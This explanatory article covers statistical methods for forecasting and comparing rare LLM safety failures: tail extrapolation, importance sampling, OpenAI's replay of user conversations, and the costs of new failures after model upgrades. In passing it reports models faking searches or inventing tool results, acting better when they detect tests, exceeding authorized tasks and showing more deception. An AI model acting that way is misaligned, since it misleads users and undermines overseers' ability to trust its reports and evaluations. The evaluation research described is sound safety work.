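Real models can be closer to B than to A. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* sampled a Qwen model's answers to 5,694 safety prompts, five times each in one run and 150 times each in another. The average failure rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had the same failure rate, about 1,850 prompts would have had at least one failure in five tries, and nearly all 5,694 would have had one in 150.

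Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. When the models always picked the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 tries per request it had done so for more. After 10,000 tries, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, with each percentage calculated from that model's answers alone.

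How often users repeat a prompt depends on the users, so a company has to estimate it for its own service. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues, partly for this reason, that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. The calculation above also assumes that repeated outputs are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes the same assumption but warns that server conditions could make the outputs correlated, in which case the usual error bars would be too narrow.

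### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

To forecast any of the three measures, a tester needs the upper end of a model's distribution of failure probabilities, including prompts too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues begin by measuring p on each test prompt. In most of their experiments they did this without sampling, by calculating the probability of one particular harmful output from the model's token probabilities. They then convert each p to a score,

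ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Next they take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for roughly the riskiest prompt in 1,000 and the tenth highest for the riskiest in 100. They fit a straight line through these ten points,

ln S = aψ + b,

where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The formula printed in their paper has the sign of b reversed, but Schwarzer and Niekum give it correctly.) The last step converts the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

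A straight line on this scale means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The factor is then two-thirds. If the line stays straight, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will fail with probability 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 with probability 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. We could therefore test 1,000 prompts, find none that fails more than about once in 10,000 tries, and still predict that a set of 100,000 will contain one that fails about once in 60.

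The same line gives the other two measures. The behavior frequency is the value of S where the line reaches the threshold. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, using measured probabilities for common prompts and the line for rarer ones.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends toward one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the regular way a language model's error falls during training. The straight line is therefore a plausible guess, to be judged by how well it forecasts.

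### How accurate the forecasts are

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous information. They tested two Claude models and their base models, making forecasts from small subsets of the prompts and checking them against larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

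Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, the figure was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. These misses were small in absolute terms because the probabilities were often minute. A forecast that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

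The other measures were somewhat easier to forecast, with an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude for behavior frequency and 1.3 for aggregate risk. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating the probability of a fixed output, and the worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

These deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and their prompts came from the same distribution as the test prompts. Nobody has done this kind of check on the much longer extrapolation from a few thousand test prompts to billions of real ones.

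Real prompts were also harder to forecast than prompts written by a model. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic messages that people had sent to a chatbot. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60.

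The forecast error has several sources. One is noise from relying on a few top scores, which has the same distribution for every model except for its scale. Another is curvature in the tail, which the forecast assumes follows a straight line. The forecast can also miss badly when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacked, because the scores on other prompts may not be enough to predict how the model will handle it.

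An error that raises or lowers both forecasts by the same factor doesn't change which model ranks as safer. But the last two parts of the error depend on the shape of each model's tail, so they can change the ranking. Given the forecasts' record so far, a gap of less than a factor of ten between two forecasts is weak evidence about which model is safer. A high forecast is a good reason to investigate a model, but a low one provides little reassurance.

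### Measuring rare failures directly

Testers can sometimes avoid extrapolation by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model internally so that it gives harmful answers more readily. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many outputs, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. It requires access to the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly direct more of the sampling to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

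These methods measure the risk of a given prompt, and that risk can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested, and the probability of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude. They then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. They split the rewordings at random, so both groups could contain versions of the same request, which made the task easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

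Other researchers sample more heavily from the prompts likely to cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million ordinary samples. They varied the names and numbers in school math problems and found that a few values caused most of the failures. By sampling those values more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer outputs, though the reduction was usually much smaller. On one family of problems, three models that all scored above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. They estimated each model's rate separately, using the same distribution of problems.

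In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of a rare failure in stages, using only the model's answers. They looked for runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of answers to the first 1,000 prompts exceeded 878 tokens. They generated variations on the prompts that produced those answers, kept only the variations whose answers also exceeded that length, and took the longest tenth again. After three such rounds, 33.5% of the sample reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. For GPT-5.4, at a different reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

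The prompts were strings of tokens built from random numbers, so these figures don't predict how often customers will see such answers. The figures also depend on how the prompts were built. One Nemotron model's estimate was 54.5% under one prompt distribution and 0.9% under another.

Estimates for the rarest failures are still unreliable. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that search for failing inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, and two models that both received zero would appear tied. Another method tended to overestimate, and did best when the researchers penalized underestimates heavily.

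### What pairing can add

Pairing can still make a comparison of rare failures more precise, as it did in table 1, but only if both models tend to fail on the same prompts. Randomly sampling outputs makes that overlap harder to see. If the same one prompt in 1,000 is risky for both models, and each fails on it once in 1,000 tries, then each model's failure rate is one in a million. With one output per model, though, they both fail on only one prompt in a billion, so pairing adds almost no precision even though the risky prompts are identical. A tester who measures each model's failure probability on each prompt can compare the probabilities prompt by prompt, and the shared risk cancels out of the difference.

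Those probabilities are more similar when the models are more closely related. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same prompts designed to get around safety training, and measured how often each model failed to refuse. The correlation across prompts was 0.984 for two models that shared their initial training run, 0.811 if the runs used the same data but different random seeds, and 0.779 if the data differed too. Pairing should therefore help most with two versions of one model. However, one-in-a-million failures on ordinary prompts may overlap less than failures on these adversarial ones.

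Even with a high correlation, the riskiest prompts can differ between models. Among pairs of models from separate training runs on the same data, only 27% shared the same most effective attack out of 91 methods. A tester who saves money by concentrating on A's weak points may therefore need different prompts for B, in which case evaluating the models separately can be cheaper.

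## OpenAI's replay of user conversations: same contexts, separate rates

A company that already runs a chatbot can take realistic test prompts from its own logs. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, takes conversations that users had with its current model and has the model it plans to release write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

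### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2, and OpenAI is considering replacing it with GPT-5.4. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and keeps only the part of each conversation up to and including the chosen message. This part, called the prefix, may contain several earlier replies by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.

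An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet. The team then settles on one grading prompt for each kind, and another model uses it to label every reply. The share of replies that show a given misbehavior is the forecast of its rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, the team grades its real conversations in the same way and compares the two rates.

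The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The 20 categories ranged from harassment and sexual content to inventing the output of a tool. All were rare, occurring between 2 and 322 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

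Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual as a result. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, the rate was at least 98.9%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler ways of forecasting. One uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real users' prompts in nine categories of disallowed content that led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumes that each type of misbehavior will be as common as it was with the previous model.

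Replay was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common, though the comparison rests on few cases. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, there were 13 cases where the real rate of a comparable category changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, the scores were four out of four and two out of four. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts. Without that category, the scores would be 9 and 7 out of 10.

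Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, with some errors about ten times larger. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4.

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
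| helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. Calculator hacking was forecast to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

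Over all 20 categories, replay did not predict better than the assumption that nothing would change. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring rule measures how improbable the observed counts were under each forecast, which gives common misbehaviors the most weight, and the miss on fabricated facts hurt replay's score more than the miss on calculator hacking. An earlier version of the comparison slightly favored replay, before the team corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts.

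Replay was closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this split favors replay because assuming no change is always wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. Nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group.

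The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set six weeks later, so these were also not quite forecasts. But the team had not yet looked at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted the new set to them.

### Errors from the conversations and errors from the simulation

A forecast can go wrong because GPT-5.4's users have different conversations from GPT-5.2's, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, once they had them. Write 5.4→5.2 for the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and 5.4→5.4 for the rate when it continues its own. Then

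(5.4→5.2) / real rate = [(5.4→5.2) / (5.4→5.4)] × [(5.4→5.4) / real rate].

The first bracket compares rates for the same model in the same simulation on different conversations, so it measures the error from using old conversations. The second compares the simulated rate with the rate in real use, for the same model and the same source of conversations, so it measures the error from the simulation. The forecast can be right by luck if the two errors cancel, for example if old conversations double a rate and the simulation halves it.

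The largest errors, including most of the miss on calculator hacking, seem to have come from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since fixed the problem. If the team is right about the cause, later forecasts should be better, though these results can't confirm it.

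As with tail forecasts, an error that multiplies both models' rates by the same factor doesn't change which model has the higher rate. But a badly simulated web search can change that if it affects only the model that searches more.

### Why one rate per model suits a release decision

The logs contain the old model's reply to every prefix, so OpenAI could grade both models' replies and build a joint table for each misbehavior. A fairer table would use new replies from both models, since the simulation would then affect both. But Williams and colleagues report only each model's rate, which is usually enough to decide whether to release a model.

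The developer wants to know whether one candidate misbehaves too often. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI canceled the planned October launch of a model that had shown more deception than its predecessor in internal tests and had gone beyond its authorized tasks. To judge a candidate against a fixed standard, the developer needs only that model's failure rate. Two separate rates are enough to compare it with its predecessor, unless new failures are worse than familiar ones.

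OpenAI first used replay as a check, and would have investigated further if it had shown a large increase in a serious category of violation. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, estimates that about 47 in 100,000 of the model's outputs would break the harassment policy before other safeguards are applied. Replay can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which require tail forecasts or targeted tests.

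For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It had both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the final turn of each task. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged GPT-6 Astra on 34 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 73.

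The system card gives these counts without a joint table, but a reader can still work out that the gap is unlikely to be luck. If the monitor flagged both models on k tasks, it flagged only GPT-6 Astra on 34 − k and only GPT-5.6 Sol on 73 − k. McNemar's test then gives

z = 39 / √(107 − 2k).

The z statistic is 3.8 if the flags never coincide and 6.2 if k is at its maximum of 34. Both values are well above 1.96. Groups of similar tasks would reduce z, but the difference would stay significant unless they multiplied the variance by almost four.

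OpenAI used the matched records for one purpose, to account for the models' awareness of being tested. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness on 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so test awareness might partly explain its good behavior. OpenAI therefore removed every task on which either model showed awareness. Removing only the tasks on which each model itself showed awareness would have left two different sets of tasks. On the remaining tasks, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither method detects awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

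Outside researchers can run similar comparisons on public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave 15 models from four developers the same 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and reported one misbehavior rate per model. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented conversations. The two methods used entirely different prompts but ordered 53 of the 55 possible pairs the same way. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may be measuring general quality more than serious misbehavior, but the agreement shows that two tests don't need the same prompts to rank models alike.

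### Why real failure rates can mislead

When both models are already in use, their users may send different mixes of prompts, which would distort a comparison of how often each model fails in practice, as it did for the two laboratories' reports. Suppose B is better on both easy and hard prompts, but people choose it for difficult work, so half of its prompts are hard, compared with a tenth of A's.

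| Failure rate on | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| easy prompts | 2% | 1% |
| hard prompts | 10% | 8% |
| A's traffic (90% easy) | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| B's traffic (50% easy) | 6.0% | 4.5% |

If the company replayed A's conversations using B, B would fail on only 1.7% of them, compared with 2.8% for A. The company's records make A look much safer because B's recorded failure rate, 4.5%, comes from different conversations.

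The company could also correct the comparison without rerunning either model. It would sort both logs into easy and hard prompts, then average each model's failure rates on the two groups using the same weights for both models. This works only if the categories account for what makes prompts difficult. If B's "hard" prompts are harder than A's, B will still look worse than it is. Replay avoids this problem because both models are tested on the same prefixes.

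The company can't learn from replay which conversations people will have with the new model. Suppose B failed on 3% of easy prompts instead of 1%. B would then fail 3.5% of the time on A's traffic, more than A, but 5.5% of the time on the harder traffic, less than A's 6.0%. If the release of B leads people to bring harder work, replaying A's old conversations would wrongly make A look better. Williams and colleagues warn that people may use a more capable model differently, and that their good results for closely related models don't show how the method would handle a big jump in abilities.

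Usage also changes while a model stays the same. For a typical category in the OpenAI study, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes in the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation, but the team concluded that it should probably have used the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period. Forecasts based on WildChat prefixes, which come from much older conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic, and picked the better of two models only 64% of the time.

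### Test sets made from the old model's failures

A company might instead test the candidate model on the prompts where its current model failed. This is a sensible way to check whether known problems have gone away, but a poor way to choose between the models. Suppose the current model, A, fails on 60 of 1,000 prompts and the candidate, B, fails on 70, with 30 prompts in common. Tested only on A's 60 failures, B would fail on half as many prompts as A, even though it fails more often overall.

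| Test set | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 prompts | 60 | 70 |
| the 60 prompts A failed | 60 | 30 |
| the 70 prompts B failed | 30 | 70 |

B looks twice as good as A on A's failures, although it is worse overall, and A looks more than twice as good as B on B's failures. The comparison is biased against the model whose failures make up the test set, because the set contains all of that model's failures and leaves out the prompts on which only the other model fails.

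B's 50% failure rate on the prompts A failed is the share of all prompts that both models fail, 3%, divided by A's failure rate, 6%. It doesn't measure how B does on the 940 prompts that A handled correctly. B could fail none or all of those, for an overall failure rate of 3% or 97%, and its result on this test would still be 50%. The comparison is unfair even though both models get the same prompts, because the company used A's results to choose them.

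Random sampling of responses makes the bias worse. Suppose A has a 6% chance of failing on every prompt. If the company collects 60 of A's failures and runs A on those prompts again, it will see about four failures, so A will appear to have improved by 94% without having changed. Rerunning A alongside the new model removes this part of the bias, but prompts on which A always fails would still count against it.

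OpenAI built Challenging Prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it states in the GPT-5.4 system card that error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. This selection may help explain why error rates on these prompts predicted real changes so poorly, though Williams and colleagues did not test that explanation. Their results don't fit its simplest version, in which the prompts come mainly from the previous model's failures and so make each new model look too good. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, error rates on Challenging Prompts rose in eight of the nine categories, while real rates rose in only four of those eight. The prompts may instead be too unlike most of what users write. They are still useful for testing how a model behaves in difficult cases, which a random sample of conversations would rarely include.

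### When the models' own replies change what comes next

Replay gives both models the same context for one reply. After that, they no longer face the same prompt, because one model's answer may satisfy the user while the other's leads to a complaint or a follow-up question.

A comparison of single replies can therefore miss a difference between the models. Suppose A and B each fail on 1% of replies, but A finishes a task in one reply and B takes three because it keeps asking for confirmation. Replay gives both a failure rate of 1%. Over whole conversations, A fails in 1% and B in about 3%, if B's failures are independent across replies.

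The new model, B, also has to continue from the earlier replies of the old model, A. If A misunderstood a request at the start, B has to work from that mistake, even though it might have handled the conversation well from the beginning. The replay also misses early mistakes that B would have made and that would have caused trouble later. For ordinary chats with similar models, this may not matter much. The factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.4 includes the effect of continuing another model's conversations, and in OpenAI's early experiments, simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

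A model can also play the user and respond to whatever each candidate writes. OpenAI does this in its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where problems may appear only after a long exchange. It reports the share of messages that comply with its policies. By that measure, the two models in the example would still look equal, since both fail on 1% of their messages.

Agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, can diverge much further. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each one can change a file or return information that affects the next step. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the record of the original run and could execute code in a copy of the project, look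 up past tool results, and read from network services without changing anything.

To check how realistic the simulation was, they showed a third model one real run and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, which is about what guessing would give. In the later test of GPT-6 Astra, with a different model as judge, the figure was 42.6%. The record of the original run helps less when the new model takes a different path, so the simulation may be least accurate for the model that differs most from the old one. Ordinary chat logs are also of little help with agent work. When Sheahan and Carroll used chat logs from WildChat to predict real rates, their errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agent work as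 for the others.

Two agents can still start from the same task, and a tester can compare whether each one failed by the end. But the more their paths differ, the less correlated their results may be, and the less precision the tester gains from pairing. If both models are safe enough to release to users, a company can instead randomly assign new conversations to A or B. Each model's replies then affect the rest of its own conversations, and both models get the same mix of users. This kind of trial produces two separate failure rates but no joint table.

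## Replacing a model people already use: the cost of new failures

A randomized trial can't show how many conversations A would have handled well and B gets wrong. If people already rely on A, those new failures can do more harm than the ones they expect. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions that the old version would have prevented.

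Prompts and software also become tied to one model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) warns that a new model may look worse than it is if testers give it a prompt written for the old one. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that two coding agents solved fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Claude Opus 4.5. Live-SWE-agent fell from 78.0% to 71.2%, while mini-SWE-agent fell only from 76.8% to 75.6%. The paper's explanation is that an agent whose prompts and code are closely interwoven is more sensitive to small changes in the model.

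### A more accurate assistant that lowered scores

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test the effect on people. Online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective, with recommendations from an AI assistant called Marvin. A worker who accepted a recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead have the game compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. But its mistakes followed a pattern (for instance, it might be wrong about all blue squares), and workers who learned the pattern could make money.

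After 75 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new version erred only on objects that the old one had also got wrong, such as small blue squares, and these workers scored higher than they would have with the old version. For others, the new version made mistakes on objects that the old one had got right, and their scores fell below those of workers who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin.

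This can happen because the possible gain is small. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn about $2.40 from the last 75 objects with the old version and $2.55 with the new one. Accepting a single wrong recommendation costs 16 cents, which is more than that gain.

### When the switch pays

Suppose every failure costs c, and a new failure costs an extra k. (In this section k is a cost, not the number of joint failures.) Write a and b for the failure rates of the old and new models, and n for the new-failure rate, the share of all prompts that A handles correctly and B gets wrong. Switching from A to B pays if

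c(a − b) > kn, or equivalently k/c < (a − b)/n.

In the running example, the failure rate falls by 10 per 1,000 prompts. Table 1 has 5 new failures, so switching is worthwhile if k/c is below 2. Table 2 has 50, so k/c must be below 0.2. In Bansal and colleagues' game, a failure that the worker expects costs the 4 cents that a correct recommendation would have earned (c), and an unexpected one costs 16 cents more (k). So k/c is 4, at least until workers learn the new pattern, and a company with costs like these should keep A under either table.

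The company can't calculate n from the two failure rates because n equals b minus the overlap. The extra cost arises only when A succeeds and B fails on the same prompt, so the loss can't be split into separate terms for A and B. Separate rates still settle some cases. The new-failure rate can't exceed b, so switching is worthwhile if k/c is below (a − b)/b, which is 0.2 here. If B fails more often than A, switching is never worthwhile. The company needs the joint table only when B is better overall and k/c is above 0.2.

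The rule favors whichever model people already use. With table 2 and a k/c of 0.5, a company that uses A should keep it. A company that uses B should also keep it, because moving to A would raise the failure rate and cause 60 new failures. So two companies with the same prompts and costs can both be right to use different models.

The extra cost doesn't apply to every new failure. If the doctor always double-checked predictions about young patients, a new mistake about one of them costs only c. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish an update that is compatible with one user's understanding of the system from an update that introduces no new errors. A company that counts every new failure in n gets an upper limit on the harm. Its estimate of n may also be rough, since five new failures in 1,000 prompts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Even if the one-point gap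 is exact, the break-even k/c under table 1 could therefore be from about 1 to 5.

### Two ways to count new failures

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of updates to image classifiers. They define the negative flip rate as a share of all test cases. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition for language tasks. In one update it reports, the new model was 0.35 percentage points more accurate but newly failed on 2.8% of cases, eight times the gain in accuracy.

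Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Subtracting that score from 1 gives this second flip rate. The two rates are nearly equal when the old model rarely fails, as in table 1, where they are 5 in 1,000 (0.50%) and 5 in 940 (0.53%).

When the old model is weak, new failures can be a much larger share of its correct answers than of all prompts. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested an update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The old model got 1,245 right, and the new one got 365 of those wrong, which is 29.3% of the old model's correct answers but 12.2% of all questions. The 12.2% figure belongs in the switching rule, because the fall in the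 failure rate is also a share of all prompts.

Yan and colleagues also report a relative rate, which is the share of all cases that flip divided by (1 − a)b, the share that would flip if the two models failed independently. For A and B, (1 − a)b is 4.7%, so the relative rate is 11% in table 1 and 106% in table 2.

### How many new failures recent updates cause

Sheng and Lu studied six updates of small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on six benchmarks. How many new failures an update caused depended heavily on the kind of prompt. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 2.1 points but caused new failures on 12.2% of the questions, for a break-even k/c of only 0.17. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the same update raised accuracy by 3.1 points and caused 31 new failures among about 1,300 problems, for a break-even k/c of about 1.3. The difference may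 be partly because the models had to answer the MMLU-Pro questions without working through them. The old model got fewer than half right, and some of those were probably lucky guesses.

For stronger models, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists results on SWE-bench tasks before and after upgrades, and the share of tasks where the two versions' results differed. Subtracting the gain in success rate from that share and halving the result gives the share of tasks that only the new version failed.

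| Upgrade | Solved before | Solved after | Results differ | New failures | Break-even k/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 to M2.5 | 61.6% | 77.6% | 22.4% | 3.2% | 5.0 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 58.0% | 66.0% | 17.6% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 12.0% | 5.6% | 0.14 |

The new-failure rates are fairly similar, so the break-even point depends mostly on the size of the gain. A company most needs to know about new failures when the upgrade is small and the current model is already good. In the first two rows, the agent software around the model also changed, and such a change can matter more than a new model. With a newer version of mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini scored 6 points lower and newly failed on 13.2% of the tasks.

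*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) covers the most recent models in these studies. The models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct if it matched a human's. With a simple prompt, replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong, and replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini did so for 28.0%. A second prompt made the model grade passages against a list of questions. With that prompt, the rate for the GPT replacement was only 11.5%, but the rate for replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8% to 11.5%, so neither prompt is safer for every update.

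The paper describes these rates as shares of the old model's correct grades, but they must be shares of all grades. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time with the simple prompt, so losing 28% of its correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, but GPT-5 Mini's accuracy was about 21 points lower. As a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, the loss was about 48%.

### Predicting new failures and falling back on the old model

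A company could keep both models and send risky prompts to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested several signals that might identify those prompts. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence in its answer worked best. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident on a question it got wrong than on one it got right in 82–85% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On harder math and on programming, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the new model's answer often helped. No signal was best for every task or every update.

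In deployment, nobody knows which questions the old model would get right. When Sheng and Lu ranked all the MMLU-Pro questions, the success rate of the confidence signal fell to 59–63%. This is probably because low confidence also marks questions that both models fail, where going back to the old model doesn't help.

They then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of prompts to the old model, in three cases. On HumanEval, going back from Gemma 2 to Gemma 1.1 for these prompts repaired 5 of 17 new failures and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or three problems. They picked the signal after seeing the results, so a company shouldn't expect to do as well. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a fallback based on one signal repaired 12 of 45 new failures but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, which implies that it lost about 16 of the new model's improvements. By the switching rule, this fallback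 is still worthwhile if k is more than about a third of c, because each repair saves c + k and each lost improvement costs c.

The same calculation works for a system that combines old and new components. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a keyword search with newer search models that find passages for a language model to read. On 3,452 questions, one of these models, BGE, found a relevant passage for a net 1,177 more questions than the keyword search, but failed on 97 where the keyword search had succeeded. Merging the two ranked lists, while still returning only ten passages, reduced these new failures to 23 and the net gain to 873. Merging therefore avoids 74 new failures but gives up 304 net successes, so it is better only if k/c is above 4.1.

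Fallback also requires the old model to remain available, but commercial providers retire their models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* puts the cycle at roughly 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five migrations away from retired models happened after the model had stopped responding. Once the old model is gone, a joint table can no longer affect the decision to switch, but a company that made one earlier can use it to warn users about the prompts that have become riskier.

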